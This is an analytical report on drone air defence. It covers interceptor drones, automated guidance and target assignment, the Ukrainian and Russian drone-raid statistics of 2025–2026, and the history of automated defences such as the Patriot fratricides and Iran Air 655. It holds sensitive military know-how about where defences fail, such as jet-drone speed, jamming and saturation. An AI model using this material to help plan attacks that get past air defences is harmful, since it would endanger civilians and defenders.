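An interceptor drone is usually a fast quadcopter that rams the attacking drone or explodes beside it. The Ukrainian STING costs about $2,300, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council (2026) says the country made 100,000 interceptors in a year and that more than 60 per cent of their missions succeed. A crew can launch a quadcopter within a minute of placing it on the pad and can launch several dozen in a short time, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting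 Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026).

With this many interceptors, pilots can become the scarcest resource. In a manual interception, the pilot uses radar data to fly the interceptor to the right part of the sky, searches for the target through its camera, then chases the target and steers until the interceptor hits it. An interceptor with a top speed of 310 km/h takes about two minutes to fly ten kilometres. In that time, ten pilots can attack only ten drones, even if they have a hundred interceptors ready.

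*Newly-announced Litavr interceptor is a model microcosm of Ukraine's drone innovation programs* (Euromaidan Press) describes a control system that lets pilots steer interceptor drones from hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. More than ten manufacturers are building it into their drones. With this system, any free pilot can take the next target, wherever it appears, but each interception takes as long as before.

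The last few hundred metres are the hardest to fly by hand. An interceptor chasing a 185 km/h Shahed at 310 km/h closes the final 500 metres in about 14 seconds. A jet drone flying at 500 km/h is too fast for it to catch from behind, so the pilot has to meet it head-on. They then close at 810 km/h and cover the 500 metres in just over two seconds, which leaves almost no time to correct a mistake.

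With automatic final guidance, software takes over the last part of the interception. It recognises the attacking drone in the camera picture and steers towards it. In June 2026, Ukraine announced a system that automates 95 per cent of an interception, from launch to hit, and said that it had worked in combat in the Kharkiv region. According to *Next-generation interceptors*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the operator follows the tracks on a screen, selects a target and gives the command to engage, which Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* describes as a single click.

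The 95 per cent figure does not measure how much operator time the system saves. If the operator needs ten seconds to check a track and click, one person can start twelve interceptions in the two minutes a pilot spends on one. The operator uses those ten seconds for work that image recognition at the end of the flight cannot do, such as making sure the track is not a friendly aircraft.

In July, RBC-Ukraine (2026) described the Litavr quadcopter as the first fully autonomous interceptor of its kind. It can take off and chase its target by itself, but that leaves open who selects the target. Defense Daily reports in *Media Gaggle With Lt. Col. Alex Morse* that Ross's American task force is also evaluating autonomous targeting software for a small interceptor called the Bumblebee.

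Automation does not increase an interceptor's top speed. Litavr reaches about 350 km/h, while Russia's newer jet drones reach 500 to 600 km/h. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine's first jet-powered interceptor, the Alexa Spatium, entered service on 21 August 2026. hromadske (2026) adds that a crew can launch it from a mobile catapult within minutes, and that it can return if it finds no target. It has television and infrared sensors and a radio link for remote control. Russian manufacturers have begun to fit jammers to their attack drones, which gives a further advantage to interceptors that can finish the approach without a radio link.

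The next step is to launch interceptors in groups. A planned Ukrainian system called ALITA would reportedly have 64 interceptors, with a person verifying the targets. It appears to be the 64-drone battery that Kokhanovskyy, the source for the test near Bakhmut, is building. Its current status is unconfirmed, and there is no firm evidence that it has shot down a drone or entered service. How much it could do would depend heavily on the speed of verification, since one person spending ten seconds on each target would need almost eleven minutes to release all 64 interceptors.

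### Matching weapons to targets

Once a defence can launch many interceptors at once, someone or something has to decide which of them attacks which drone. Engineers call this weapon-target assignment. The program needs a list of tracks, an estimate of the damage each drone would do, a list of available weapons, and the chance that each weapon would stop each drone. It looks for the assignment with the lowest expected damage:

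expected damage = V₁(1 − P₁) + V₂(1 − P₂) + …

V₁ is the damage that drone 1 would do if it got through, and P₁ is the chance that the weapons assigned to it stop it. The program produces a list that pairs weapons with targets and recalculates it as the raid develops.

Taking the best available shot first can give a poor result. Suppose interceptor A has a 0.9 chance of stopping a near drone and a 0.8 chance of stopping a distant one. Interceptor B is slower, and its chances are 0.8 and 0.1. A defender following a "greedy" rule makes the best single pairing first, A against the near drone, which leaves B with the distant one. This stops an average of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 drone. Sending A to the distant drone and B to the near one stops an average of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

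There are 6.25 million ways to assign targets to four weapons facing 50 drones. If each weapon attacks a different drone, a procedure called the Hungarian method quickly finds the best assignment without checking every one. The problem becomes much harder when several weapons may fire at one drone or when a crew can save a shot for later, so practical programs often compute a good assignment rather than the best one.

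Even a perfect calculation fails if decoys or swapped tracks make the inputs wrong. Frequent recalculation can also do harm, because when the estimates fluctuate, interceptors may turn from one target to another and reach neither in time.

### Two simulated defences

*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) tested whether software could learn to set these priorities by trial and error. In the simulation, four aimed weapons defended three zones of different value against 50 drones. The software received noisy estimates of the drones' positions and explosive power, along with the direction and readiness of each weapon. It chose a target for each weapon and lost points when a drone hit a zone, losing more for bigger explosives and more valuable zones. Training took 80 million steps.

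Palmas compared the trained software with a handwritten rule that ranked drones by their explosive power, their distance from the zones and the zones' value. Across 500 simulated attacks, the software let through 41 per cent of the greatest possible damage, compared with 52 per cent for the rule. The weapons were also locked on to a target for 67 per cent of the time with the software, up from 53 per cent with the rule.

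The rule's score ignored how fast each drone was flying and how far each weapon would have to turn, while the software received the weapons' directions and enough past positions to work out speeds. A rule that accounted for both might have closed part of the gap. The attacking drones also followed fixed paths and included no decoys.

The arena was only 200 metres across. At the simulated speeds of 10 to 30 metres a second, a drone flying straight at a zone would reach its centre in roughly 4 to 16 seconds. Palmas intends the software to advise a human operator, who would approve or change its suggestions, but at this pace an operator could hardly check each suggestion for four weapons.

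Pandey and Muniraj (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, simulated six drones defending a zone against ten attackers when the defenders did not reliably detect every attacker. A program ranked the attackers by how soon each would reach the zone, how certain its position was and how it was connected to the rest of the swarm. It then paired defenders with attackers using the Hungarian method and limited how often a defender could switch targets.

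The defenders stopped 99.9 per cent of the attackers over 5,000 runs with perfect sensing, and 85.6 per cent with uncertain sensing. If each of ten attackers had an independent 85.6 per cent chance of being stopped, the defenders would stop all ten only 21 per cent of the time. In a separate set of 100 runs with uncertain sensing, Pandey and Muniraj found that the defenders stopped every attacker in 23 per cent of runs. That share fell to 7 per cent when they replaced the Hungarian method with a greedy rule.

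Most of the program's other refinements made little difference, and its elaborate ranking of attackers mattered far less than the pairing and the sensors. Without the forecast of each attacker's risk, the defence still kept out every attacker in 23 per cent of runs, and the average computing time fell from 2.6 seconds to 0.4. When the program ranked attackers only by how much time they had left, the figure was 26 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

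Real interceptors would probably do worse than the simulated ones. The simulated defenders could fly at least three and a half times as fast as any attacker, but a 310 km/h interceptor is less than twice as fast as a Shahed and slower than a jet drone. A simulated defender could also stop an attacker by coming close enough, then go after another. An interceptor that rams its target is destroyed by the hit, so six of them could stop at most six of the ten attackers.

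## What the drone attacks of 2025 and 2026 show

Defence crews in Ukraine and Russia have faced raids far larger than those in the simulations. Their results are the best available evidence of which part of a defence fails first against hundreds of drones, though the figures come from the two governments themselves.

### The growth of the attacks

Russia launched 188 drones against Ukraine in one night in November 2024, then a record, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia launches record 188 drones against Ukraine overnight, Air Force says*. In *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, Anokhin (2026) counts 54,538 launches of attack drones and decoys during 2025. The monthly total rose from 2,629 in January to 6,297 in July and then mostly stayed between 5,000 and 6,000. Anokhin suspects it stopped rising because the factories had reached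 their limit or were short of parts.

Russia's largest attack so far came on 24 March 2026. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia launches record 948 drones at Ukraine in 24 hours* (2026) describes 392 drones and 34 missiles overnight, then 556 more drones between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Ukraine's air force said it had shot down or suppressed 906 of the 948 drones and the other 42 had hit. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Bombards Ukraine With Over 850 Shahed Drones in Relentless Day-and-Night Attack* describes a continuous assault in October, when Russia again came close to the March total.

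Ukraine's attacks have grown faster. On 25 March, Russia's defence ministry reported downing 389 drones, the most in any night of the war until then (CP24's *Russia says it shot down almost 400 Ukrainian drones*, 2026). By 26 June the nightly figure had reached 660 (Newsday's *Ukraine unleashes one of its heaviest drone bombardments of Russia*, 2026). On 16 November the ministry announced 1,336, passing the record of 1,254 set on 29 October (The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine unleashes record drone barrage on Russia, damages Crimea bridge*).

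The ministry has since reported 1,246 drones shot down on 28 November (Chronicle.lu, *Russia Says It Downed 1,246 Ukrainian Drones Overnight*, 2026) and 918 on 3 December (Deccan Chronicle, *Russia Says It Shot Down 918 Ukrainian Drones in Overnight Attack*, 2026). An anonymous tracker, Owl Insight, lists 1,441 for the night after the 1,336, which would be the record (*Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, 2026). It puts the total of Russia's claims for November at 15,848 drones shot down. Russia launched 6,421 drones in its own night-time attacks that month.

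### How Ukraine's interception rate rose and fell

Ukraine stopped 98 per cent of Russia's long-range drones in February 2025 but as few as 80 per cent in October, Unmanned Airspace reports. Anokhin gives several reasons for the drop. Many targets were close to the front or the border, so the drones had only a short way to fly. New antennas made the drones harder to jam, cameras and radio modems let operators steer some of them round the defences, and the constant raids used up the defenders' ammunition.

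Ukraine's interception rate recovered as interceptor drones became common. The defence ministry put it at 80.2 per cent in December, 85.6 per cent in February and 89.9 per cent in March (Ruitenberg, 2026, *Ukraine claims near-90% air-defense success in March as attacks increase*). Russian attacks rose from 5,345 in February to 6,600 in March, but the number that got through fell from about 770 to about 670 because Ukraine added defensive capacity faster than Russia added drones. In the Kyiv region, interceptor drones destroyed more than 70 per cent of the Shaheds in February.

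According to the Kyiv Independent, Ukraine stopped around 95 per cent of Russian drones at its peak. It did about that well against the largest waves, but not over a whole month. KAS (2026), a German political foundation that analyses the air force's reports, gives an average of 90.1 per cent for June. For May, KAS counted 634 drones that got past the defence. Russia launched nearly 7,500 that month, so Ukraine stopped about 92 per cent.

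Russia then switched to jet-powered drones. A Ukrainian presidential adviser counted 300 in June and about 1,500 in July, according to Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026). Russia launched 2,800 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August*. Ukraine's average interception rate for all drones fell to 86.8 per cent in July, which KAS blames mainly on the Geran-4, one of the jet models. Meduza reports rates of 88 per cent for 27 August and 79 per cent for 31 August. On 13 November Ukraine stopped 80 of 117 drones, or 68 per cent, and 63 of the 117 were jet-powered, according to UNN's *рф атакувала Україну 117 дронами* (2026).

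Jet-powered drones cost more to build, and Russia launched fewer drones in total over the summer, but more got through. Ukraine intercepted about 55 per cent of the 2,730 jet-powered drones that Russia launched in September. Roughly 1,230 got through, nearly twice the number of drones of all types that did in May.

The defence has since improved. On 6 December, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that his forces were stopping at least 80 per cent of jet-powered drones and 95 to 100 per cent of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather. He called the remaining 20 per cent "a bloody awful situation for us" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

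### Why the jets got through

Ukraine's air force reports jet drones separately, so readers can compare how the same defence did against fast and slow drones at the same time. ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026) also gives figures for Russia's raid on the same night. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) covers late November. For the night before 2 December, UNN's *рф атакувала Україну 77 дронами, більшість реактивні* (2026) gives the number of drones stopped, and *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave* (Vivdych, 2026) gives the number of jets launched.

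| Period | Jets stopped | Other drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Night before 16 November | 55 of 77 (71%) | 76 of 81 (94%) |
| One week in late November | 77% | 91% |
| Night before 2 December | 34 of 52 (65%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

If operators had been too busy to follow the tracks or approve the shots, more of the slow drones should have got through too. Meduza also cites a BBC report that in late August the jet drones came three or four at a time, occasionally ten, about every half hour. One person can follow three or four objects by eye, and an officer who needs ten seconds for each approval could approve shots at ten drones in under two minutes.

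The defence failed at the engagement step because the jets outrun most interceptor drones and Ukraine had too few weapons that could catch them. A Ukrainian official told The Wall Street Journal that the country had a few hundred interceptor drones that were fast enough and needed thousands. F-16 fighters account for 40 per cent of the jets brought down, according to Drapatyi, but they are short of air-to-air missiles. So a defence may have many cheap interceptors and still have almost no weapons that can stop one type of target.

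Speed probably also made the earlier steps harder, since a jet at 500 km/h leaves a crew about a third as much time as a Shahed does. Some jets may have got through because somebody hesitated or a radar detected them late, and the published totals don't distinguish these from jets that outran their interceptors. The defence also relies on communications. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported in October that interruptions to Starlink's satellite internet service were threatening the recovery.

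Russia's difficulty appears to be different, since the drones it faces are slow. ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026) puts their cruising speed at about 150 km/h but notes that they fly very low, where radar has trouble detecting them. They have hit a refinery in Omsk, 2,500 kilometres from the border. Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told the outlet that Russia's air defence was never meant to cover the whole country, and that Ukraine has learned enough about it to find the gaps. If Withington is right, many of these drones get through without any Russian crew having to make a decision about them.

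### How far to trust the counts

Ukraine's interception rate covers decoys as well as armed drones, so shooting down a decoy raises the rate even though it uses a shot and protects nothing. OSW (2026), a research centre in Warsaw, notes that the 948 drones of 24 March included decoys. In December 2025, Russia launched 5,131 drones, of which 3,065 were armed. Anokhin counts 886 hits, which is 17 per cent of all the drones launched but 29 per cent of the armed ones.

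The rate also counts drones that nobody shot down. Of the 188 that Russia sent in November 2024, Ukraine reported 76 shot down and 95 "lost", presumably through jamming. Counting both gives an interception rate of 91 per cent, though guns and missiles accounted for only 40 per cent. Jamming is a good defence, but when a track vanishes, it is hard to know whether the drone crashed or dropped below the radar's horizon.

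Analysts who start from the same air force reports can reach different numbers. For December 2025, KAS counts 987 drones that Ukraine failed to intercept, about a hundred more than the hits Anokhin counts. The extra drones were probably neither intercepted nor recorded as hitting anything. Other figures are harder to reconcile. Meduza writes that Ukraine was shooting down 95 to 98 per cent of propeller-driven Shaheds in the winter of 2026, when the ministry's rate for all targets was between 80 and 86 per cent. Jets were still rare, so they cannot explain the gap. *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites an industry representative who said that jets made up about 15 per cent of Russia's drones in June, but the adviser's count of 300, out of just under 6,000, is about 5 per cent.

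Russia's figures are much less informative. Its defence ministry announces how many drones it has downed, but not how many came or how many hit. The headline that Ukraine "fires 1,336 drones" therefore presents a Russian claim about interceptions as a count of launches. Withington's rule of thumb is that 10 per cent get through. On that assumption, Ukraine launched about 1,480 drones on the record night and about 150 hit. But the same announcement would also fit an attack of 2,672 drones in which half got through.

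The counts also cover different periods. The Russian ministry's overnight total usually runs from ten in the evening to seven in the morning, according to Russia Herald's *Russia stops record number of Ukrainian drones overnight* (2026). Owl Insight counts a night as twelve hours, and Ukraine's figure of 948 covers a full day. Russia had already reported a higher full-day figure in the summer, when it claimed to have intercepted 992 drones (Meduza's *Ukraine sends 992 drones at Russia in a single day* (2026)).

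Both governments want to reassure their people, but Ukraine also needs missiles from its allies, which gives it a reason to admit what it cannot stop. Even for nights when its defences did badly, it publishes the number launched and the number of places hit, so an outsider can at least check that the figures add up. Its rates are therefore a reasonable guide to trends, such as the gap between jet and propeller drones, but not to the exact share of armed drones that got through.

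Drones can also do a lot of damage when the interception rate is high. Ukraine stopped 96 per cent of the drones on 24 March, but 42 still hit. In the western city of Lviv alone, drones injured at least 32 people, according to the Kyiv Independent. In June, when the rate averaged 90.1 per cent, KAS counted 485 objects hit. If an attacker sends 1,000 drones and the defence stops 95 per cent, 50 get through, the same number as when it stops half of 100.

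### Large totals, spread over hours and whole countries

These totals don't show that people could stop the same number of drones converging on one place. The 948 drones arrived over 24 hours, an average of one every 91 seconds. That is almost exactly the pace of the five-hour raid in the earlier example, which a single operator could have handled with time to spare. Crews across Ukraine shared the work. ACLED's *Witold Stupnicki on Russia's largest drone attack on Ukraine* (2026) lists daytime strikes on Lviv, Ivano-Frankivsk, Ternopil and Vinnytsia, cities far from the front and from one another.

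The drones did not come at even intervals, and there were more to track at once than arrived in an hour. The daytime wave averaged about 62 drones an hour. If each was in the air for four hours, around 250 were flying at once. But software does the tracking, and each crew had to deal only with the drones that came near it.

A long flight over defended country gives the defence several chances. If a drone has to pass three crews, each with a 0.6 chance of stopping it, only about 6 per cent get through. A drone aimed at a town near the border may pass just one crew, and then 40 per cent get through. This may be why Anokhin finds that Russia's largest attacks usually had the lowest hit rates:

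| Attack in December 2025 | Drones launched | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 December | 653 | 60 (9%) |
| 22–23 December | 635 | 39 (6%) |
| 26–27 December | 519 | 25 (5%) |

On some days with only 100 to 200 drones, 40 to 50 per cent hit. If the biggest raids had saturated the defence, a larger share of their drones should have hit than in smaller raids. The comparison is imperfect because the big raids contained more decoys and often flew deep into the country, while many smaller ones struck near the front. Still, there is no evidence in these figures that 650 drones in a night were more than Ukraine's defence as a whole could handle.

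The drones may help the missiles get through. Anokhin argues that the main purpose of the big drone raids is to exhaust the air defences so that the much more expensive missiles can reach their targets. On the night before 24 March, Ukraine stopped 93 per cent of the drones but only 25 of the 34 missiles. Ballistic missiles are hard to stop in any case, so the drones don't explain all of the difference.

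The attack on Moscow on 16 November came the closest of these cases to a mass attack on one place. The city's mayor said that about 600 drones had set out towards it, and that the defenders had shot down 191 on the approach and destroyed most of the others far away. He did not say how quickly the 191 arrived. If they were spread evenly over a nine-hour night, one would have arrived about every three minutes, and a small crew could have handled them. If they all came within ten minutes, one would have arrived about every three seconds. At 15 seconds per decision, that would have kept nearly five operators constantly busy, so the four in the earlier example would have fallen behind.

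Russia, by contrast, has spread its attacks on Kyiv over many hours. On 27 August the city had 13 air-raid alerts totalling 15 hours, and over four days at the end of that month Russia launched nearly 1,500 drones, about 800 of them jet-powered (Basmat, 2026, in *800 Russian jet-powered drones launched over 4 days*). Such a prolonged attack tires crews and uses up ammunition, but it seldom makes anyone judge a hundred targets in a minute.

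Most of the drones also follow preset routes, but a Russian military blogger cited in ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 29, 2025* (2025) said that Russian crews could now pilot some Geran-2s, Russia's version of the Shahed-136, in real time. Each piloted drone needs a trained operator, and Anokhin suggests that this may be one reason why Russia's launches stopped growing in late 2025. If so, the attacker was also short of people. Neither kind of drone tests a defence against machines that reassign targets among themselves after losses.

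### American forces, the Red Sea and the war with Iran

The attacks on American forces in October 2023 involved far fewer drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell describe strikes on three bases within two days. Militias sent two drones at al-Asad in Iraq, and one was damaged but got through and injured several soldiers. Defenders at Harir, also in Iraq, stopped the single drone sent there. At al-Tanf in Syria, one drone was shot down and another hit the base. In total, two of the five drones got through, even though the defences were well equipped and far from saturated.

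Pettyjohn and Campbell also quote a description of the USS Carney's ten-hour battle in the Red Sea as the most intense for an American warship since the Second World War. The battle is good evidence that a trained crew can defend a ship for hours, but weak evidence about whether a crew could defend one against hundreds of drones in a few minutes.

The war with Iran in 2026 put American defences in the Gulf under heavier attack. The Kyiv Independent reports that Iranian drones got through them and caused billions of dollars in damage, and that Ukrainian specialists and interceptors went to help protect American bases. By late March, according to Ruitenberg, President Zelenskyy was touring Middle Eastern countries under Iranian drone attack to offer them Ukraine's experience. The cost of the damage is a poor guide to the interception rate, since one drone that hits a large radar can cause more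 expensive damage than fifty that hit sheds.

In April 2026, Ukraine intercepted 17 per cent of ballistic missiles, down from an average of 37 per cent in the first quarter. KAS thinks the likely cause was a shortage of interceptors, including those for the American Patriot system, after heavy use in the Iran war. Defenders in Ukraine and the Middle East were drawing on the same stocks, as they had on a smaller scale in June 2025, when the United States sent its own forces in the Middle East a shipment of anti-drone rockets meant for Ukraine.

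### The sinking of the USS Simpson

In September 2025, the US Navy used drones to help sink a retired frigate, the former USS Simpson, in the Atlantic. Defense One's *The Navy used drones to sink a retired warship* reports that the warship Cooperstown launched four drones and one uncrewed boat at the frigate, and that they made three strikes. Other live fire in the exercise also hit the frigate before it sank.

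The Simpson had left service in 2015 and was an empty hull with no crew to defend it, so the exercise tested whether the drones could find and hit a ship, but not whether a ship could stop them. The drones in the students' simulation, by contrast, had to get past a destroyer's guns. The attackers in the Atlantic also worked at their own pace. Staff on shore did most of the coordination, and the commander once paused most drone flights for a few days while engineers investigated suspected interference with communications.

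## When machines make the defensive decision

Ukrainian crews can approve most of their shots one at a time because Russia's drones arrive over many hours. Crews who expect missiles have less time, and since the 1980s the US military has had air defences that can select a target and fire at it without human approval. With these systems, people make most of their decisions before the attack, when they choose the machine's mode and rules, and can do little once it begins except stop the machine.

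### Defences that already fire by themselves

The simplest example is the ship-mounted Phalanx, the naval version of the Army's rapid-fire gun. Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* explains that its radar detects fast objects coming towards the ship and that the gun can shoot at them without human permission. The crew decide when to switch on automatic fire and can stop the gun from firing.

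Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects a ship's radar to its missiles and guns. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how crews write rules, called doctrine statements, for the system. A rule might cover every track approaching from the east below 300 metres at more than 900 km/h. In the most automatic mode, the ship fires at any track that matches an active rule. The crew can switch off a rule or block all firing with a key-operated switch.

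Patriot, the US Army's main land-based missile defence, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it cannot fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. The Army uses automatic mode against ballistic missiles because they come too fast, and engaging them is too complex, for people to take part in each step (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an Army psychologist, based *Patriot Wars* on more than 35 years of work with the system.

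Engineers adapted the logic of that mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where no airliners fly. Patriot works lower down, among civilian and friendly aircraft, where the software is more likely to mistake one object for another. The mode also gives operators few chances to influence a single engagement, so their choice is close to all or nothing.

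The faster a target flies, the less time an operator has to veto the gun's decision to fire. A missile flying at 1,000 km/h covers its last two kilometres in about seven seconds. If the operator needs two seconds to notice that the gun has chosen a target, three to check it and one to press a button, about one second is left. A Shahed takes 40 seconds to fly the same distance, long enough to check one track properly. If sixty Shaheds arrive together, the operator has less than a second for each. The operator could stop all firing while checking a doubtful track, but the other drones would keep approaching.

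### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. One was a British Tornado flying back to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. A Patriot battery's radar tracked it, and the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. To the battery's crew, it looked as if they were the target. They sent the coded radio signal that prompts an aircraft to identify itself, but got no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, they had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

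The inquiry, published in 2004, found several causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not easily compare their track with the wider picture of the airspace. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, covering missiles from all over the world instead of only those that Iraq might have. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats in general and had included little about false alarms.

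Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley explains that they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The director had wanted only to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in.

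As the Patriot missile approached the place where the ballistic missile should have been, it switched on its own seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The missile destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot. Hawley doubts the crew knew at the time that they had fired at an aircraft.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, who it believed had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The director did make a mistake, but it was an easy one to make, because an order that sounded like preparation was in effect an order to fire. The standby rule put a human decision before the launch, but the person who made that decision did not know it would launch a missile.

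### Automation bias and the untrained crew

Of the eleven engagements American Patriot units carried out in that campaign, nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two destroyed allied aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviews how well the Army had fitted the system to its operators, and traces the two mistakes to choices that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

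Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training did not include the warnings. Patriot had seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army's air defence branch came to value "trusting the system without question". Crews practised fixed drills, passed tests on them and concluded that they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in control of engagements. Hawley had written an early version of *The Human Side of Automation* in 1992, and an officer on the Army's investigating team later said that it had predicted everything that happened.

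Psychologists have measured automation bias in simpler settings. For *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with gauges to monitor. Some had a computer aid that usually pointed out important events but occasionally missed one. Those students noticed 59 per cent of the events the aid missed, while students without an aid noticed 97 per cent of the same events. Both groups could see the gauges, but the students with the aid had largely stopped checking them.

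Hawley concludes from the Patriot record that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. The crew have the authority to stop an engagement but cannot tell when to use it. Hawley adds that developers and commanders often consider the official requirement for "positive human control" met if there is "a warm body" at the controls.

The shootdowns fit this diagnosis, though two events are too few to show how often a better crew would avoid such mistakes. The Tornado's silence supported the software's label, and an expert with one minute and no link to the wider air picture might also have fired. Training would probably have made more difference on 2 April, when the error was forgetting which mode the batteries were in. Hawley is not sure that any amount of training would be enough, since people are poor at watching for rare faults, as the vigilance research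 found.

The Army added oversight to the chain of decisions and taught trainees to question the software's classification. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer, that people still left the job before they mastered it, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

Crews can also trust a machine too little. Hawley accepts that a saturation attack could overwhelm people who insist on approving every step, and thinks highly automated defence is clearly necessary in that case.

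### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

The Aegis system on the Vincennes had correct data. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. Yet crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. One also reported a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably because the equipment was still picking up signals from a military aircraft at the airport. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings, and the captain gave permission to fire.

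The inquiry suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack led the crew to distort what they read. Once someone had called the aircraft an F-14, later information seemed to confirm it. Unlike the crews in 2003, who believed their software when it was wrong, the Vincennes crew misread correct information from theirs. Having a human in the loop with several minutes to decide therefore does not guarantee a correct identification.

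### Friendly fire since 2024

Most recent mistakes have happened when crews were expecting attacks. In the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier for an anti-ship missile and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second F/A-18 but missed. The Navy's investigation faulted the captain's decision, along with the strike group's training and coordination.

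Three days later, a Russian air defence missile damaged an Azerbaijan Airlines passenger jet near Grozny, where Russia was defending against Ukrainian drones. The jet crashed in Kazakhstan, and 38 of the 67 people on board died. President Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that two Russian missiles had exploded close to the aircraft.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, US Central Command announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members survived. Early the same year, the American military made the same mistake at lower cost when it used a laser against a US border agency's drone in Texas.

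These cases show that friendly and civilian aircraft are at risk when they share the sky with a raid. They do not show whether people or machines make more errors, because a captain made the decision on the Gettysburg, and the public accounts of the other cases contain little about how the crews and their software divided the work.

### How a small error rate plays out

Suppose software correctly marks 95 per cent of attacking drones as hostile, and wrongly marks 1 per cent of all other aircraft as hostile. The consequences depend on how many aircraft of each kind are in the sky:

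| Situation | Attacking drones | Other aircraft | Drones marked hostile | Others marked hostile | Share of hostile labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid over empty sea | 100 | 2 | 95 | 0.02 | 0.02% |
| Raid near a busy city | 100 | 500 | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| Quiet day near the city | 1 | 500 | 0.95 | 5 | 84% |

Over the empty sea, the software has a one in fifty chance of marking at least one innocent aircraft as hostile. Near the city, it marks about five, so automatic fire could bring down airliners. Most of its alarms on the quiet day are false.

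People can help most on the quiet day, because there are only about six alarms and plenty of time to check them. In the raid near the city, one officer would need nearly 17 minutes to check a hundred alarms at ten seconds each. That raid is the difficult case because the defence needs automatic fire to keep up, but automatic fire could also do the most harm there.

Patriot's record in 2003 shows the same effect. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. Many of those sorties never came near a Patriot battery, but the risk to a single flight was still small. Yet friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of what Patriot engaged, because only nine real targets arrived.

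The example treats each error as independent. Interference or a wrong setting can affect many tracks at once, and the ballistic missile track of 2 April did not come from a misread aircraft. A 1 per cent error rate from a test would not cover such faults.

### What American rules permit

The Pentagon's main rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it last reissued in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as this report does, and it includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, such as Patriot in automatic mode.

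A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. The directive exempts some defences from this review. A weapon qualifies if an operator supervises it, it selects only equipment, not people, as targets, and it protects a base or a crewed vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks". It can be some distance from the base it protects. Another exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. Exempt weapons must still pass ordinary testing and legal review.

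The materiel condition keeps the military from using this exemption for a weapon that targets soldiers. But the condition depends on identifying targets correctly. In both Patriot shootdowns, the targets appeared to the crews and their software to be missiles, which are materiel.

Under the directive, supervision means that an operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the directive sets no minimum time for the operator to intervene. It also calls on developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" without giving a figure. All autonomous weapons must complete their engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must stop or request an operator's input.

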